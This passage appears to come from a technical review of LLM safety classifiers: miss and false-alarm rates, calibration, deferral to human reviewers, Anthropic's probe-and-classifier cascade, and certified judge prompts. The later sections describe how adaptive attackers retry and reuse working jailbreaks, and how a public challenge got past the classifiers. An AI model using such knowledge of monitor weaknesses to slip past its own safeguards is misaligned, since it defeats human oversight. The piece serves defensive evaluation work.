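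Under this policy, a message with a 1% chance of being harmful goes to a reviewer, even though the filter is 99% confident that it is harmless. Experiments on review usually follow a simpler rule and send reviewers the least confident decisions, those with p closest to 0.5, which makes sense if misses and false alarms are equally bad. Their results show how review reduces total errors, but not how it reduces misses.

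### Opposite errors on the same benchmark

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) measured misses, false alarms, calibration and the effect of human review on the same set of items. The benchmark draws about 200 items from each of seven public safety datasets, and roughly half of the items are harmful. The items include replies to users, adversarial prompts, offensive statements about groups, and harmless prompts that look dangerous. Each model chose between two lettered options, flag or do not flag, and its confidence was the verdict probability of the chosen letter.

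The table gives the results for six general-purpose models. The last column, calculated from the two before it, shows the share of a model's errors that a reviewer would see by checking the least confident half of its decisions. A random half would contain 50% of the errors.

| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE before and after one temperature | Error rate, all decisions | Error rate, most confident half | Errors sent to review |
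|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368, 0.118 | 46.4% | 33.2% | 64% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.125, 0.048 | 32.2% | 24.7% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.198, 0.035 | 25.5% | 12.0% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.194, 0.051 | 20.5% | 8.4% | 80% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.169, 0.037 | 17.3% | 8.4% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.125, 0.038 | 13.6% | 4.4% | 84% |

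Llama flagged 85% of the benign items, and OLMo missed 54% of the harmful ones. Llama had the highest overall error rate in the table but missed about as few harmful items as Gemma.

All six models were overconfident. Fitting one temperature per model on half of the items reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, averaged over 20 random splits. This correction leaves the order of two-option verdicts unchanged, so the same items would go to review with or without it.

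Before the correction, OLMo appeared at least as well calibrated as the other five models, although it missed more than half of the harmful items. The overall ECE did not show how much calibration differed between harmful and benign items. OLMo's ECE was 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on benign ones, while Llama's was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones.

Having people review the least confident half of each model's decisions lowered every model's remaining error rate. The rate fell by two thirds for Qwen2.5 32B, because it made most of its errors with low confidence, but by less than a quarter for OLMo, because it missed many harmful items with high confidence.

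#### From a balanced test to real traffic

Half of the benchmark's items are harmful, so its overall error rates do not apply to a service where harm is rare. Hu gives a formula for converting them:

cost per message = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

where π is the share of messages that are harmful and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If 1% of messages are harmful and the two errors count equally, OLMo costs 0.10 per message and Qwen2.5 32B costs 0.19, so the model that misses over half of the harmful items looks better. Flagging nothing would cost only 0.01. If a miss is 100 times worse, OLMo costs 0.64, Qwen2.5 32B costs 0.27 and flagging nothing costs 1.00.

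False-alarm rates on ordinary messages are probably lower than these, since some of the benign items come from a dataset meant to provoke false alarms. But a rate near 20% would have to be much lower before anyone could use such a model to filter every message.

Guard models raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose models. Hu tested four guard models on six of the datasets, leaving out one about everyday moral judgements. On those six, the general-purpose models averaged 32.9% false alarms and 18.2% misses.

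| Guard | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |

ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, which explains many of its misses. Adjusting a threshold is a poor remedy for those misses, because the guard may be applying its own policy correctly. WildGuard and Aegis had lower rates of misses and false alarms than the general-purpose average, but their training data overlapped with the datasets that share their names.

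Whether a model mostly misses violations or mostly raises false alarms can also depend on trivial details of the prompt. When Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag", OLMo's misses fell from 80% to 2% of the immoral actions in the moral-judgement dataset, while its false alarms rose from 3% to 73% of the acceptable ones. The swap reversed the direction of error in four of the 12 model-dataset combinations tested, all four with OLMo or Gemma. A designer should therefore measure both error rates again after any change to the prompt.

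### Scores that leave no room for a threshold

A service that screens every message needs a strict threshold to keep false alarms rare, which works only if the highest scores differ enough from one another. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) compared two guards that classify a model's replies to text and images. ResponseGuard classifies a reply in a single pass, while GuardReasoner-VL-3B, an earlier guard from another team, first generates about 238 tokens of reasoning.

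At their ordinary thresholds, ResponseGuard and GuardReasoner detected harmful replies almost equally well, with average F1 scores of 77.3% and 76.6%. Their probabilities were very different, with GuardReasoner's almost exactly 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases. When Na limited false alarms to 1%, GuardReasoner kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content.

The likely reason is that the verdict token repeats a conclusion the guard has already written out. Sampling several chains of reasoning and averaging the verdicts would probably not help much, since a new chain changed only 2.5% of verdicts on text and 7.8% on images.

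ResponseGuard's scores were more useful for deferral. Its ECE was 0.043, and fitting a single temperature reduced it to 0.015. Deferring the half of cases with the lowest confidence scores reduced the error rate on the rest from 17.2% to 5.5% overall, from 15.3% to 4.1% on text, and from 20.1% to 8.4% on images. Confidence scores were lower on average for images, so more of them would go to review, which is appropriate because the guard made more errors on them.

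A filter can also check a reply while the model is still writing it. ResponseGuard did this after every sentence and stopped 95.0% of harmful replies before they ended, but it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. Repeated checks may account for part of that rate, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flags 3% of harmless sentences, independently of one another, it will interrupt 26% of harmless ten-sentence replies. Na chose ResponseGuard's threshold to stop replies early, so a service that screened all its traffic would need a threshold that interrupts far fewer harmless replies.

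### Thresholds in new settings

In these experiments, the items used to measure the effect of review all came from the same datasets. A deployed filter may face formats and topics that nobody considered when choosing its threshold.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, trained a small guard on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten in several forms, such as a prompt, a conversation and a log of an AI agent's actions. During training, an extra loss compares the guard's confidence c in one version of a case with r, the average probability that it gives the correct label on other versions. The loss is

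0.2 × max(0, c − r − 0.05)² + 0.1 × max(0, r − c − 0.05)²

so overconfidence costs twice as much as equally large underconfidence. With c = 0.95 and r = 0.70 the penalty is 0.008, and with the values exchanged it is 0.004.

The researchers then chose a confidence threshold on held-out cases of the same kind, requiring that the guard decide at least 80% of them without review. They applied the threshold unchanged to three new tests, ATBench, PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench. ATBench contains logs of agents using tools. In the other two, the guard must judge whether behaviour breaks a written policy supplied with each case.

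| Test | Coverage without the extra loss | Coverage with it | F1 on accepted decisions without it | F1 with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 34.1% | 73.3% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| PolicyGuardBench | 41.9% | 78.4% | 79.9% | 67.2% |
| DynaBench | 40.7% | 75.9% | 85.4% | 82.3% |

A team that had planned to review at most 20% of cases would have had to review 58% to 66% of them without the extra loss and 22% to 27% with it. The guard had a better F1 without the loss, but it also accepted far fewer decisions, so the better F1 does not show that its scores ranked cases better. A fair comparison would set both versions to the same coverage, but Pham and colleagues do not report one.

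In the new settings, a temperature fitted on the original kinds of case was less effective than the extra loss, leaving an ECE of 0.12 to 0.22 compared with 0.06 to 0.10. The large improvements from a single temperature in Hu's benchmark, where the fitting and test items came from the same datasets, may therefore not last when the traffic changes.

#### A second model that judges the first

Some guards output only a verdict, and privacy rules may forbid people from reading users' messages. For such cases, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (*CorrectGuard*, 2026) trained a second model to estimate whether a guard's verdict is correct. Its input is the message and the verdict, but not the guard's probabilities. They used 13 safety datasets, holding out each one in turn for testing and training on the other 12.

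With the best of these models, the system could accept about 36% of Qwen3Guard 8B's decisions at a 10% error rate, and about 60% at a 20% error rate. Across the three guards tested, the best figures at a 10% error rate ranged from 24% to 36%. The guards made many errors on the unfamiliar datasets; Qwen3Guard, for example, averaged 68% accuracy across them.

The second model's ranking carried over to new datasets better than its calibration did. In the best case, it separated right verdicts from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78, but its ECE was still 0.21. Faulkner and colleagues therefore advise against treating its scores as probabilities and suggest setting thresholds from measured error rates.

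That advice is hard to follow when nobody can label the new messages. The researchers used the test labels to draw the risk–coverage curve that gives the 36%, so a deployed system would not know exactly where to set the threshold. The 10% also combines misses and false alarms. On average, Qwen3Guard missed 46% of harmful items and wrongly flagged 7% of harmless ones, so a service would need to know how many of the accepted errors were misses.

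### Anthropic's classifiers on real traffic

Anthropic has published figures from real conversations for filters aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. Language models generate training examples for the classifiers from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop the reply at any token.

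An early prototype withstood thousands of hours of testing by people paid to defeat it, but it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. For a later version, limited to chemical weapons, the researchers tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit was at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on a public set of longer conversations. This is the same kind of choice as in the Neyman–Pearson theorem, made here by testing on examples.

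The later version reduced the success rate of automatically generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post on the same work. Sharma and colleagues had removed prompts that failed even against a model without safety training, so the 86% does not mean that most attacks on Claude succeed. Miss rates depend on which attacks are tested. On a sample of what people had written while testing the prototype, about 14% of attempts succeeded without classifiers and 0.5% with them.

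#### Is 0.38% a rate or an increase?

Sharma and colleagues report that adding classifiers to the model increased refusals for ordinary users by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in the 5,000 conversations they tested. Anthropic's post adds that the increase was not statistically significant.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the next version, calls the same 0.38% a refusal rate and compares it with a new rate of 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls the 0.38% an increase, then describes 0.05% as an 87% drop. The two figures measure different things. An increase counts only requests that the model would otherwise have answered, while the 0.05% counts every request that the filter flagged, including those the model would have refused anyway.

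The newer paper allows a better comparison because it also reports refusal rates on real traffic for a rebuilt version of the older design and for two intermediate designs. The table shows these rates alongside the serious weaknesses that paid testers found.

| Design | Computing cost relative to the older design | Serious weaknesses found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
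| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a large classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

By these figures, the final design refused about a third less traffic than the older one and slightly more than the two intermediate designs. Its clearest advantage is that it costs less to run. The evidence that it is harder to defeat is weaker than the rates suggest. At the older design's rate, testers would be expected to find three or four weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have about a 12% chance of finding one or none, assuming finds occur independently.

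The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, in which the classifiers scored real conversations alongside the live service. Nobody labelled each conversation as harmful or harmless, so 0.05% is the share of all traffic flagged, which is close to the false-alarm rate if harm is rare.

#### Deferral instead of refusal

The final design has two stages. A linear probe, similar to the correctness probes described earlier but trained to recognise harm, reads Claude's internal activations during every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, made from a smaller Claude model, which reads the prompt and the reply together. The final score is a weighted sum of logits:

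0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

The probe still counts at the second stage because the two make partly different errors, so combining them works better than either alone.

The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so the first stage had a coverage of about 94.5%. The complete system refused 0.05% of traffic. If the probe had refused everything it flagged, it would have blocked about 110 times as many exchanges. Because escalation does not affect the user, the first threshold can be low enough to catch nearly all known attacks.

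The second classifier cannot correct the probe's misses, because it receives only the exchanges that the probe flags. If the probe catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the second stage confirms 97% of those, the system catches 95% overall.

Because the probe scores every token and one flag can end a reply, it also has to keep false alarms from accumulating. Cunningham and colleagues average its logits over 16 consecutive tokens during training and use a running average in deployment, so a single unusual token is not enough to trigger it. Their training loss also gives most weight to the tokens the probe scores as most likely to be harmful, so the probe can score a harmless opening as harmless even when the exchange later turns harmful. In their tests, averaging and weighting each improved detection at a fixed false-alarm rate, and using both worked best.

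### Certified prompts and adversaries who adapt

*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) offers a guaranteed miss rate for general-purpose models used as filters. The model reads a safety policy in its prompt and answers only "block" or "allow". Because it gives no score, there is no threshold to adjust, so the researchers choose among prompts instead.

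The simpler method generates 20 candidate prompts and tests each on harmful examples that were not used to write it. It computes an upper bound on each prompt's miss rate, using the exact bound from threshold certification with the correction for multiple tests, and keeps the prompts whose bound is within the limit. From these, it picks the prompt that allows the most benign messages. A second method rewrites prompts in response to the test results, and restricts what it can learn from the test data so that the guarantee stays valid.

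The guarantee holds with 90% confidence. The table shows the second method's results with GPT-5.4 mini on new examples from two prompt injection datasets. In prompt injection, someone tries to slip unauthorised instructions to a model.

| Limit on misses | BIPIA: miss rate | BIPIA: benign allowed | Deepset: miss rate | Deepset: benign allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 78% | 4% | 94% |
| 20% | 14% | 85% | 5% | 99% |
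| 30% | 18% | 89% | 9% | 100% |

On new data, every certified prompt kept misses within its limit, including the prompts for another model. The simpler method found no prompt it could certify in four of its 12 settings, while the second method always found one. The guarantee covers only misses, not false alarms, and at the strictest limit the filter blocked 22% of benign items on BIPIA.

Only harmful examples count towards the bound on the miss rate. With 20 candidate prompts and a 10% limit on misses, a prompt that misses nothing must be tested on at least 51 harmful examples, or 528 if the limit is 1%. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, finding 51 in ordinary traffic would mean labelling about half a million messages. Designers therefore use collections of known attacks, and the guarantee covers new attacks only if they come from the same source.

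An adversary who adapts deliberately breaks this assumption, because they can try again after a failure and repeat whatever works. If a filter misses 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts give a 64% chance that at least one gets through. Once the adversary reuses the successful one, the miss rate on their messages could approach 100%. The certificate would still be correct for the old collection of attacks, but not for the messages the filter now receives.

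Jawad and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover such adversaries, but they tested repeated attempts. With up to 100 attempts per item, at most 7% of items got past a prompt certified at 10% for GPT-4o mini, while two prompts from ordinary optimisation methods let through about 80%. The certified prompt's miss rate on single attempts was 2%. If attempts were independent, that rate would have grown to 87% over 100 attempts, so the prompt's verdicts must have been very consistent. However, it allowed only 58% of benign items.

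Attackers who learn from their failures are a harder test for a safety filter. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to defeat a version of its classifiers on eight questions about chemical weapons, and left the classifiers unchanged for a week. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a single method that worked on every question. An automatic grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough, which is help a real attacker would lack. Even so, the result shows that a low miss rate on earlier attacks can be a poor guide to the miss rate on later ones.

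Online methods that adjust a threshold during use, such as the one Lee and colleagues tested, can tolerate an adversary who chooses the questions. But they learn from feedback on each answer, and a person who has obtained forbidden information has no reason to report it. Failed attempts leave more evidence, and Anthropic suggests investigating users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and updating them when a weakness appears.
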